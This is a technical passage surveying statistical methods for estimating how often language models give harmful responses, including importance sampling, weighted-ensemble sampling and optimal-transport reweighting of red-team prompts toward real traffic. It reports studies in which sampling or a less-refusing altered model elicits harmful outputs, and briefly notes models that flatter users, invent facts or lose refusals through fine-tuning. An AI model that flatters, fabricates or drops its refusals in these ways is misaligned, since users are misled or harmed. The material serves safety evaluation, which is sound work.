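### Sampling rare harmful responses

Some harms are rare because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. It might refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million responses to that one prompt.

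Importance sampling can reduce this number. The evaluator draws responses from a proposal distribution in which harmful responses are more common, then reweights them using the plain estimator, with the proposal as the source P and the tested model as the target Q. Each model assigns an exact probability to every response, so the weights don't have to be estimated as they do for prompts.

In the ideal case, importance sampling needs far fewer draws than direct sampling. Suppose the tested model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the proposal half the time, and both give the various harmful responses in the same proportions. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0002, and 500 draws give a relative standard error of 4.5%. Direct sampling would need five million draws for the same precision. But if the proposal rarely produces some harmful response that the tested model gives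 more often, that response gets a very large weight when it does appear. Owen warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

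Their proposal was a version of the tested model that they had altered to refuse less often. A stronger alteration produces harmful responses more often but also makes the weights more extreme. To limit the weights, they mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal, which also ensures that the proposal can produce every response the original can. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

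Angell and colleagues then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request with estimates from 10,000 direct ones. Most agreed closely, and the researchers put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. They also measured how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 harmless prompts for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

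The comparison is less informative for the rarest harms. At a rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 direct responses contain about ten harmful ones, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. At a rate of one in 10,000, 10,000 responses contain one harmful one on average. The comparison also excludes requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response, which are the cases where the method would be most useful.

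### Weighted-ensemble sampling

A later method doesn't need an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses at once with the tested model and pause them at regular intervals. They then:

1. Sort the unfinished responses into groups that seem about equally likely to end in harm.
2. Copy responses in the groups with few members and drop some in the groups with many.
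3. Share each group's total weight equally among its remaining members.
4. Let the model continue all of them until the next pause.

For example, if one of 100 equally weighted responses looks dangerous, the method might replace it with ten copies, each with a weight of 0.1% instead of 1%. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses. Liu and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but poorly chosen groups make it less precise.

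The first test of the method used a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. The results cover 40 runs of 14,336 responses each. The table gives rates per 100,000. Savings are relative to direct sampling, so a value below 1 means the method needs more responses.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
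| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, best groups | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, groups based on toxicity score alone | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |

Liu and colleagues don't report a saving for the April method, so the 0.6 comes from applying their formula to its standard deviation. The weighted ensemble's average was 4.2% from the reference rate, compared with 34.7% for the April method. Liu and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the estimates varied so much between runs that chance could explain both errors, and the reference rate itself is based on about 13 toxic stories. The ensemble's smaller standard deviation is better evidence, and it implies at best a roughly twofold saving. The ensemble also rarely returned an estimate of zero,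 whereas direct sampling with the same budget would do so in about 84% of runs.

The researchers then tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests in five runs of 1,024 responses each. The table shows the average for each of three types of harm, followed by the standard deviation between runs. The last column is the calculated standard error of direct sampling with the same budget.

| Harm type | Reference rate | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble | Direct sampling error |
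|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

The weighted ensemble was closer to the reference for all three, but was clearly less variable than direct sampling only for illegal goods, the rarest. The April method did much worse than in its own study, though this may not have been a fair test. Its proposal is supposed to produce harmful responses more often than the tested model, but only 2.34% of its responses to the disinformation request were harmful, slightly less than the reference rate.

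The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt and reused the old responses. At the lowest threshold, the April method's estimate was 58% too low, because its proposal had concentrated on responses that met the old definition. The weighted ensemble's errors ranged from 1% to 14%.

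Both methods work best with access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. A weighted ensemble can form the groups from harm scores alone, but it was less accurate on the StrongREJECT requests when it did.

### From one prompt to many

These methods estimate f(x), the probability of harm for one prompt, and the overall failure rate still depends on which prompts the evaluator chose. If f(x) varies between prompts, the standard error for m randomly chosen prompts with k direct responses each is given by

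SE² = Var(f(x)) / m + E[f(x)(1 − f(x))] / (mk),

where E is the average over prompts. More responses per prompt reduce only the second term. Suppose a model responds harmfully half the time to 10% of prompts and never to the rest. With 100 prompts and one response each, the standard error is 2.2 points. With unlimited responses to the same 100 prompts, it is still 1.5 points.

Real variation between prompts can be much larger. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

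The researchers used the risks measured on 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given risk level. But the test included no shift between source and target, because they had split the rewordings at random. Both parts had the same mix of requests and often contained versions of the same request.

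## Matching two datasets with optimal transport

Importance weights depend on how common each kind of prompt is in the source and in the target, so they fail when the two sets have no kinds in common. Optimal transport instead uses distances between prompts, so it can match a target prompt to a source prompt that is only similar. This makes it attractive for sets like those of Kumar and colleagues, whose classifier could tell almost perfectly which set a prompt came from. To measure the distances, researchers usually convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text.

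### The transport problem

Each source prompt i starts with a mass a_i, and each target prompt j needs a mass b_j. The masses on each side add up to 1, so n unweighted source prompts have a mass of 1/n each. The cost C_ij is the price of moving one unit of mass from i to j, usually the distance between them or its square. A transport plan is a table whose entry T_ij is the amount of mass that goes from i to j. The optimal plan minimises the total cost

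Σ T_ij C_ij,

where no entry is negative, each row adds up to the source prompt's mass (Σ_j T_ij = a_i), and each column adds up to the target prompt's mass (Σ_i T_ij = b_j). If the cost is the distance itself, the lowest possible total is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. A plan can split one prompt's mass among several target prompts, whereas a transport map moves all of it to a single position.

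Suppose the source contains a fraud request and a question about self-harm, each with a mass of 0.5, and the target contains a similar pair with masses of 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. The transport costs below are invented.

| From source to target | Cost | Exact plan | Regularised plan (ε = 2) | Ignoring distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud to fraud | 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Fraud to self-harm | 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
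| Self-harm to fraud | 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Self-harm to self-harm | 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Total cost | | 2.10 | 2.27 | 3.00 |

In the exact plan, 0.2 of the fraud mass goes to the self-harm target because the fraud target has no room for it.

The exact problem becomes slow for large datasets, since 1,000 source prompts and 10,000 target prompts give a table of ten million entries. Most researchers solve an entropy-regularised version, which minimises

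Σ T_ij C_ij − ε H(T), where H(T) = −Σ T_ij log T_ij.

The entropy H is larger when the plan spreads mass more evenly, and ε sets how much that counts. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the solution by simple rescaling:

1. Fill a table with the values exp(−C_ij/ε), which are large for close pairs and small for distant ones.
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it add up to a_i.
3. Multiply each column by whatever factor makes it add up to b_j.
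4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and the columns are both right.

This is the raking procedure applied to a table of closeness instead of a table of counts. As ε approaches zero, the result approaches the exact plan. As ε grows, the result approaches the last column of the table, where the distances have no influence.

A plan can supply weights for the source examples, move them towards the target, or help to estimate the target's class shares.

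### Weighting by nearest neighbours

The row constraints fix the source weights in advance. To obtain new weights, the evaluator has to drop those constraints so that the amount of mass transported from each source prompt can vary.

The problem is then easy to solve because each column can be handled separately. Target prompt j must receive mass b_j, and the transport distance is smallest when all of it comes from the nearest source prompt. Each source prompt's weight is therefore the total mass of the target prompts for which it is the nearest source prompt. Reygner and Touboul (2020), in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion*, prove that the reweighted source converges to the true target distribution as both samples grow. Their proof doesn't require the ratio Q(x)/P(x) to exist, so the method can work where density-ratio methods fail. But the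 source must still contain prompts close to every target prompt, or the distance can't shrink to zero.

*FairWASP* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues) uses the same shortcut for a different purpose. It finds weights that change a dataset as little as possible, in Wasserstein distance, while making outcomes about equally common in every demographic group. Under a mild condition, whole-number weights are as good as any others, so the method can simply duplicate some rows and delete others. An evaluator could replace the fairness requirement with known totals for languages and harm types to get a version of raking that accounts for distances.

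Nearest-neighbour weights can be very uneven. If five of 1,000 source prompts are each the nearest neighbour of 12% of the traffic, the effective sample size is about 14. The entropy term spreads each target prompt's mass over several nearby source prompts, in proportion to exp(−C_ij/ε). Like clipping, this reduces the variance but adds bias, because some of the mass goes to prompts that are further away.

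Optimal transport returns weights even when the source dataset contains nothing comparable to the target prompts. A Thai message, for example, still has a nearest neighbour in an English-only benchmark. The weights don't show this problem, so an evaluator should also report how far the target prompts are from their matches and read the pairs that are furthest apart.

### The error bound

How wrong can the weighted failure rate be? Suppose the model's probability of a harmful response changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L d(x, x′) for any two prompts. The weighted source rate is Σ T_ij f(x_i), and the target rate is Σ T_ij f(x′_j), because the plan's columns add up to the target masses. Subtracting one from the other gives

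|Σ T_ij [f(x_i) − f(x′_j)]| ≤ L Σ T_ij d(x_i, x′_j).

The error is therefore at most L times the transport distance between the weighted source and the target. No tighter bound follows from L and this distance alone because, as Xiong and colleagues explain, the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in averages that any function with L = 1 can produce.

The bound is only useful if L is small, and for language models it probably isn't. In Angell and colleagues' tests, one rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful response from almost zero to 19%. Suppose the two wordings are 0.05 apart in the embedding and matched prompts are 0.2 apart on average. Then L is at least about 0.19/0.05 = 3.8, which makes the bound on the error about 76 percentage points or more. If changing a few words turns certain refusal into certain compliance over the same 0.05 distance, L is 20 and the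 bound is 400 points, which is useless because the error can't exceed 100. The 0.05 and 0.2 are invented, but any embedding that places rewordings close together has this problem. To guarantee an error below two points with L = 20, the average distance between matched prompts would have to be below 0.001.

Collecting more source prompts reduces the distance very slowly. With n source prompts in a space with d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). If prompts vary along 20 independent dimensions, halving the distance takes about a million times as many prompts.

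The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, since differences in opposite directions cancel. They won't cancel if red-team prompts are systematically harder than the traffic prompts closest to them. A person's question about picking the lock on their own front door is close to an attacker's question about a neighbour's door, but the same answer may be harmless in one case and harmful in the other. An evaluator can check for a systematic difference by labelling a few hundred responses to target prompts and comparing the labels with the outcomes of the matched source prompts.

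### Moving examples and carrying outcomes

Researchers in domain adaptation, which adapts a model trained on one dataset to another, often shift each source example's embedding towards its matches in the target dataset. They keep the example's label and train a classifier on the shifted embeddings. This works because the classifier takes embeddings as its input.

A shifted embedding is a position between prompts. It has no text, so an evaluator cannot send it to the language model and judge the response. The evaluator could write a new prompt close to that position, but would have to test it to learn the outcome.

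In an evaluation, a plan can therefore only carry known outcomes from source prompts to the target prompts they match. The estimated probability of failure for target prompt j is

Σ_i T_ij y_i / b_j,

where y_i is source prompt i's known outcome (1 if harmful). This could show which parts of the traffic are risky, but it can't correct the overall rate if the row constraints stay in place. Averaging these estimates over the target gives Σ a_i y_i, which is the failure rate of the original source. In the two-language example, a plan with equal source masses would return 5.1% for the 60/40 deployment, however well it matched individual prompts. The overall rate changes only if the source weights change.

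An evaluator who has the target prompts can usually send them to the model directly. Carrying outcomes over from the source dataset to the target prompts makes more sense when the model is no longer available, when privacy rules forbid resubmitting users' messages, or when judging new responses would cost too much.

### How class imbalance distorts a plan

Fixed source masses cause another problem when classes have different shares in the source and the target. Suppose prompts lie on a line. In the source, benign prompts are at 0 and harmful ones at 10, with half the mass each. In the target, benign prompts have shifted slightly to 1 and harmful ones to 11, and 90% of the mass is benign. The transport cost is the distance moved.

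| | Benign target, at 1 | Harmful target, at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign source, at 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Harmful source, at 10 | 40% | 10% |

The benign source holds 50% of the total mass, while the benign target holds 90%. Exact matching must therefore take the other 40% from the harmful source, which sends 80% of the harmful source's mass to benign targets. If the plan is used to transfer labels, 44% of the benign target mass is labeled "harmful". Better embeddings would not help, because the classes are already far apart and the shift is small.

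Reweighting the source to 90% benign and 10% harmful before matching corrects the transport plan. All benign mass then moves from 0 to 1 and all harmful mass from 10 to 11, and the total transport cost falls from 4.2 to 1. The shares have to be accurate, because if the evaluator used 80% benign and 20% harmful, half of the harmful source mass would still go to benign targets.

Nearest-neighbour weights would recover the 90/10 split here without being given it, but they are less reliable when the shift is large. If the target classes were at 6 and 16, the harmful source class at 10 would be the nearest to both, and the benign source class would get no weight. Exact matching would still pair each class correctly if the source classes were weighted 90/10. Transport can therefore handle larger shifts within the classes when the shares are known.

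### Estimating shares and aligning classes together

Label-shift methods can estimate those shares only if the prompts within each class stay the same. Two transport methods try to estimate them when the prompts within each class have also changed. Both come from research on training classifiers with labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, propose MARS, the Match And Reweight Strategy. It works as follows:

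1. Divide the unlabelled target examples into as many clusters as there are classes. The size of each cluster gives a share, but not the class it belongs to.
2. Measure the distance between every source class and every target cluster.
3. Solve a small transport problem in which all classes and clusters have equal mass. The solution pairs each class with one cluster.
4. Weight each source class by its estimated target share divided by its source share.
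5. Train the embedding and the classifier so that the weighted source is close to the target in Wasserstein distance and the classifier makes few errors on it. Repeat the share estimate every ten training steps.

In the example, the clusters are at 1 and 11, with shares of 90% and 10%. The correct pairing has a total distance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the reverse pairing has 11 + 9 = 20. Step 3 gives the clusters equal mass, so the imbalance can't distort the pairing. MARS finds the right shares if the clusters correspond to the classes and the correct pairing has the smallest total distance.

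The clustering is the weak point for safety data. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, language or topic probably separates messages more clearly than harm does. An algorithm set to find two clusters might put programming questions in one and everything else in the other. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues tested MARS on image datasets, including handwritten digits, and it did better on average than competing methods. Harmful and benign messages can look alike, so they may be harder to cluster than digits, whose class is visible in their shape.

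Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift*, take a different route with OSTAR (Optimal Sample Transformation and Reweight). They keep the embedding fixed and train a neural network φ that moves source examples, using one network for all classes. They look for the φ and the class shares p_k that minimise the total squared movement

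Σ_k E[‖φ(z) − z‖² | class k],

where z is a source embedding and E is the average over the class. The moved classes, mixed in the shares p_k, must reproduce the target distribution. A rare class counts as much as a common one in this sum. In the example, moving each class by 1 costs 1 + 1 = 2, and swapping the classes costs 121 + 81 = 202.

They prove that the solution is unique and recovers both the shares and the class positions under four assumptions:

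- The source classes form separate clusters.
- The map moves each source class as a whole onto a single target class.
- Pairing each class with its own counterpart gives the smallest total distance.
- No target class is a mixture of the others.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues' bound on the classifier's error on the target data divides the remaining mismatch by the smallest estimated class share. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the same mismatch contributes 50 times as much to the bound as it would with balanced classes. In practice, they estimate the shares with Lipton and colleagues' confusion-matrix method while training the map and the classifier.

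If the class shares are known, transport can also assign the classes. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats the examples as the source and the classes as the target, with each column of the transport plan adding up to that class's known share. The cost of assigning an example to a class is the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for that class. Suppose a classifier gives two prompts probabilities of 40% and 10% of being benign. Classified separately, both would be labeled harmful. If the evaluator knows that exactly one is benign, transport labels the first one benign, because 0.4 × 0.9 is larger than 0.6 × 0.1.

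Shin and colleagues tested this with BERT, without training it on the tasks. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 81.4% with the true shares, but only to 55.8% when they estimated the shares from ten labelled examples per class. On HateXplain, which contains hate speech, the true shares raised accuracy from 30.9% to 34.3%.

Knowing the shares alone can produce high accuracy. If 10% of comments are toxic, someone who labels a random 10% as toxic is right 82% of the time. The method also reproduces whatever shares the evaluator enters, so its output isn't evidence of how common harmful prompts are.

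### Unbalanced transport

Unbalanced transport relaxes the row and column constraints. Instead of requiring exact masses, it charges a penalty for departing from them, and minimises

Σ T_ij C_ij + ρ KL(row sums ‖ a) + ρ KL(column sums ‖ b),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the sums match the original masses. A large ρ restores the original problem. With a small ρ, mass that has no close match can stay where it is.

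In the example with classes at 0 and 10, setting ρ = 5 prevents any harmful source mass from going to benign targets. But the plan moves only 0.81 of the mass, and 75% of that is benign. This benign share lies between the source's 50% and the target's 90%, so a failure rate based on it describes neither population. When ρ exceeds about 7.3, some harmful mass goes to benign targets again.

Evaluators who want the target's failure rate should relax only the row constraints. With ρ = 3 on the rows and the column constraints held exactly, the plan in this example gives the source the correct 90/10 weights with no mismatches. As ρ approaches zero, this version becomes nearest-neighbour weighting.

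Relaxing the column constraints helps find gaps in the source dataset. Target prompts far from every source prompt receive little mass, so the evaluator can list them as traffic the dataset doesn't cover. The evaluator should report their share of the traffic alongside the corrected failure rate, which no longer includes them.

### Experiments with transport weights

No published study seems to have used optimal transport to reweight the results of a red-team evaluation. Kaur came closest by measuring how far AdvBench and HarmBench are from real user queries, but didn't use the distances to correct a failure rate. The experiments that do use transport weights use them for training, where the goal is a better model and the weights don't have to represent any population.

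Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) developed an early version of this method in *Learning to Re-weight Examples with Optimal Transport for Imbalanced Classification*. They had a large training set with classes of unequal size and a small balanced set, often with ten examples per class. They adjusted the weights of the training examples to reduce the transport cost between the two sets, then trained on the weighted examples. The cost of matching two examples combined the distance between their embeddings with a penalty for different labels.

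The error rate fell from 34.1% with ordinary training to 21.5% on a version of CIFAR-10 images in which the largest class had 200 times as many examples as the smallest. In a sentiment test with 1,000 sentences in one class and ten in the other, accuracy was 87.1%, versus 50.2% with ordinary training. Logit adjustment, which corrects a classifier's scores for class frequencies without transport, reached 86.5%. The text experiments also took their embeddings from a version of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned on 500 additional examples of each class, not on the imbalanced data.

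Distances between embeddings added very little. On CIFAR-100 with the same degree of imbalance, the error rate was 55.06% when the cost used only labels and 54.97% when it also used embeddings. With labels alone, any weights that give each class its target share have the lowest possible cost, so transport adds no requirement beyond those of post-stratification. With embeddings, an exact solution would usually have the undesirable property of giving the whole weight of a class to a single image. This follows from the nearest-neighbour result, because Guo and colleagues usually represented each class in the balanced set by one average embedding. They used entropy regularisation and changed the weights in small steps, and the resulting weights depend on those choices.

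Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, derive weights from the transport problem's dual potentials. The potential v_i of a training example is the rate at which the total transport cost rises when that example gets more mass. A high value means that the example is overrepresented or unlike the target. Their method has three steps:

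1. Build a reference set from validation examples with known subgroups, giving most or all of the mass to the subgroups that are rare in training.
2. Solve the transport problem separately within each class, which prevents matches between classes like those in the 80% example.
3. Give each training example a weight proportional to exp(−v_i/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven.

The table shows accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup. Waterbirds contains pictures of land and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds, and CelebA contains celebrity faces that the model sorts by hair colour. The subgroups in CivilComments depend on which identities a comment mentions. The last column shows the accuracy of the best competing method that used subgroup labels only for validation data.

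| Dataset | Ordinary training | Transport weights | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 71.0% | 72.9% |

On clean data, transport was about as good as its best competitors, and slightly worse on the only text dataset. It did better than them when the researchers corrupted the training labels. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, transport's worst-group accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 68.9% for a method designed to handle wrong labels. When they flipped 60% of the labels in the rare subgroups only, transport scored 78.3% and the other method 7.5%. Many competing methods give more weight to examples that a model gets wrong, including mislabelled ones. Transport gives a mislabelled bird a low weight because it looks unlike the reference birds with the same label.

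This could help evaluators find doubtful harm labels, since a prompt with a high potential for its class is worth checking by hand. However, Jo and colleagues did not test corrupted labels on text, and their method needs a validation set with correct labels for every subgroup. Their weights are also unsuitable for estimating a failure rate, because the formula in step 3 gives more weight to examples close to the reference set but doesn't make the weighted data match that set, and changing τ would change the estimate.

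The study closest to language-model safety is *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026). Fine-tuning a model on new data can weaken its refusals, especially if the data include harmful examples. The researchers mixed 10% harmful examples from a red-team dataset into 5,000 training examples. They then chose weights w to minimise

(1 − λ) × distance to safe examples − λ × distance to harmful examples,

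with λ = 0.5. The distances are transport costs between the weighted training set and two reference sets, one with 50 safe examples of the same task and one with 5,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. The researchers removed the 20% of training examples with the lowest weights and used the weights of the rest in training.

The table shows harmfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on four tasks. A language model assigned the scores, and lower scores are safer. DSIR selects data by importance weights.

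| Task | All data | Random 80% | DSIR | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimOrca (general instructions) | 0.426 | 0.360 | 0.235 | 0.197 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.291 | 0.239 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.403 | 0.482 | 0.076 | 0.074 |

Transport had the lowest score on every task, but its lead over importance weighting was at most 0.042. Removing a random 20% of the data changed the scores by up to 0.079 in either direction, even though it leaves the proportion of harmful examples about the same, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. The large improvement over using all the data is much less likely to be due to chance, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, also improved on all four tasks.

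Most of the benefit came from removing examples rather than weighting them. On SlimOrca, removal alone gave a score of 0.205 and weighting alone gave 0.377 (lower is better). The choice of reference set mattered even more. Replacing the 50 safe examples from the same task with general safe examples from BeaverTails raised the score to 0.543, which is worse than fine-tuning on all the data.

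## What must be the same in source and target

Reweighting and transport both use outcomes measured in the source to describe the target. This works only if something stays the same in both, and the methods differ in what that must be. The table lists four shared-mapping assumptions. Under each, one rule holds across populations, classes or subgroups.

| What stays the same | Methods that need it | Where it is plausible | Where it fails | Data that would test it |
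|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome for a given input (covariate shift) | Classifier odds, KLIEP, Mandoline, doubly robust estimates | One model version, with fixed settings, receives the same full prompts in the test and in use | The weights depend only on a prompt's topic, and real users ask about it for other reasons than red-teamers do | Outcomes for a random sample of target prompts, compared with source prompts that have the same features |
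| The inputs within each class (label shift) | Confusion-matrix and likelihood estimates of the harmful share | The evaluator drew harmful and benign test messages separately from the same logs | Harmful test prompts are jailbreak templates, but harmful messages in traffic are plain questions | Harm labels for a random sample of traffic, to measure the classifier's error rates again |
| Behaviour within each subgroup (group shift) | Post-stratification, raking | The evaluator took extra prompts in a rare language from the traffic itself | The test prompts in that language are translations from English, but its speakers ask about other things | Outcomes for some target prompts from every subgroup |
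| One transport map that preserves outcomes, for all classes or subgroups | OSTAR, and methods that carry a map from one subgroup to another | An app wraps every message, harmful or benign, in the same template | Attackers start to write like ordinary users, while ordinary users paste in code that resembles an attack | Labels for some target prompts in every cluster |

Post-stratification can work even when the group shift assumption fails, because it requires only that the failure rate within each subgroup be the same in source and target. The prompts within a subgroup can differ.

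Unlabelled target prompts can show that two of these assumptions are false. Under group shift, a classifier shouldn't be able to tell test prompts from real ones within language B. Under label shift, the distribution of the safety classifier's scores in traffic must be a mixture of its distributions for harmful and benign test prompts. If 30% of harmful and 10% of benign test prompts score between 0.4 and 0.6, then between 10% and 30% of traffic must too, and a figure of 45% would rule out label shift. Passing such a check shows that the prompts look as expected, but not that their outcomes are the same.

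### What a fixed model guarantees

A language model with fixed parameters and settings has a fixed probability of responding harmfully to a given full prompt. The full prompt is everything the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and any documents or search results. If the same judge applies the same standard to responses in source and target, covariate shift holds by construction.

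The guarantee no longer holds when the evaluator leaves out part of the context. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, but differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of their large forecasting errors.

It also disappears when the evaluator reduces prompts to slices or embeddings. Let φ be the features that remain. The failure rate among source prompts with those features is

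Σ P(x | φ) f(x),

an average over all the prompts that share them. The model's f(x) is the same in the target, but the mix of prompts behind φ may not be. Suppose a slice contains all questions about medicine doses, and the model fails on 10% of those that hint at self-harm and 1% of the rest. If 80% of the red-team prompts in the slice contain such a hint and 5% of the real ones do, the slice's failure rate is 8.2% in the test and about 1.5% in traffic.

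Dropping features can even hide a complete lack of overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the inputs are points in a square. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target fills the other two. The source and target don't overlap, but if we keep only the horizontal position, they become identical. Every overlap check passes and every weight equals 1. If a model failed only in the upper right quarter, its failure rate would be 0% in the source and 50% in the target, but the weighted estimate of the target rate would be 0%.

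### A failure rate that changes within a language

The same problem can arise in the two-language example. Suppose the model fails on 5% of formal prompts in language B and 55% of slang prompts. The test prompts are 80% formal, so the observed failure rate is 15%. Real speakers use slang half the time, so the model's true failure rate in language B is 30%, and the true overall rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 30% = 14.4%.

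Weights based on language still give 8.4%. The standard error is still about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5% to 11.3% and excludes the true rate. More test prompts with the same mix of formal language and slang would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

The error arises because the weights omit slang. The model still responds to each prompt exactly as it did in the test. An evaluator who had recorded slang could weight formal B prompts by 2.5 and slang B prompts by 10, and would get 14.4%.

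### Bounding the effect of omitted variables

How large can such an error be? Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a bound for the doubly robust estimator. They distinguish variables outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, from information that is in the text but that the model's representation of it has lost. Both can cause an error, which satisfies

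error² ≤ ρ² C_Y² C_D² σ² ν².

- σ² is the outcome model's average squared error on the source.
- ν² is the average squared weight. If the weights average 1, it equals the number of examples divided by the effective sample size.
- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the average squared weight would rise if the weights took the omitted variables into account.
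- ρ is the correlation between the changes that the omitted variables would make to the outcome model and to the weights.

The evaluator can calculate σ and ν from the data but has to assume values for the other three. In the slang example, σ² is 0.047 and ν² is 2, so σν is about 0.31. Slang would explain 8.5% of the remaining variation in outcomes and would raise the average squared weight from 2 to 2.9, a 45% increase. The correlation is 1 because the prompts that need more weight also fail more often. The bound is then √0.085 × √0.45 × 0.31, or about 6 points, which equals the actual error.

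An evaluator who hadn't thought of slang wouldn't know these values. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating plausible ones by hiding an available feature and measuring how much it would have explained. A rough version of this is possible in the raking example, where adding harm type to language raised the estimate from 8.4% to 9.75%. An evaluator who believes that no unrecorded feature matters more than harm type might therefore allow for an error of about 1.4 points. That allowance would have been far too small for slang. The bound also assumes overlap on the omitted variables, so it doesn't apply to slang if the test contains none.

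Lin and colleagues first tested the bound on GPT-4.1's answers to competition mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a well-known benchmark that the model had probably seen in training. The targets were two altered versions of MATH, one that changes only surface details, such as the numbers in a problem, and one that changes the logic needed to solve it. The doubly robust estimates were too optimistic for both targets, and more so when the logic had changed.

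The researchers computed the weights from several kinds of features, including word lists, older language models such as BERT, and GPT-4.1. For the version with altered logic, most of the weaker features gave a ν² close to 1, which suggests almost perfect overlap. GPT-4.1's value was much larger because its features captured the difference between the problems. A ν² close to 1 may therefore mean only that the features are too crude to show a difference.

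When the researchers assumed that the omitted variables had a strong enough effect, the bound reached GPT-4.1's true performance, but they needed the target labels to find how strong that effect had to be.

They also used the bound as a training objective. In one test, they trained a hate-speech classifier on comments from Reddit and applied it to Gab, another social media site. Performance on Gab improved as the assumed product ρC_YC_D rose from zero to about 0.06, then declined. In a test on the emotional tone of sentences, where the writers' intent differed between source and target, the best assumed product was about 0.8. In the two-language example, a product of 0.06 would allow an error of 1.8 points, and a product of 0.8 would allow an error of 25 points.

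Lin and colleagues infer that the text captures most of the difference between Reddit and Gab, or that the two differed little to begin with because the dataset's Reddit comments came from communities with users similar to Gab's. The best training setting is only indirect evidence of how strong the omitted variables are. But the test uses safety data, which is rare in this literature, and shows that an overly pessimistic bound can make a classifier worse.

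### When least-cost matching reverses the labels

Transport methods can fail in a more extreme way. In the earlier example of prompts on a line, the benign source prompts were at 0 and the harmful ones were at 10. The target had 90% of its prompts at 1 and 10% at 11. MARS and OSTAR would both choose the pairing with the shortest distances, which matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 11.

Now suppose that benign prompts moved from 0 to 11 and harmful ones from 10 to 1, so 90% of the target is harmful. The methods would still choose the pairing with the shorter moves and get every label wrong. More unlabelled prompts couldn't reveal the mistake, because the target prompts are in the same places in both cases.

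The smallest-distance assumption of Kirchmeyer and colleagues excludes this case. They note that it holds whenever each source class is closer to its own counterpart in the target than to any other target class. The assumption is reasonable when the traffic differs from the test mainly in style, but riskier when attackers disguise harmful requests as ordinary ones, because this can move harmful prompts closer to the benign class.

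### What no method can do without target labels

These examples are instances of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that two tasks can look identical in the available data even though reweighting helps greatly in one and does serious damage in the other.

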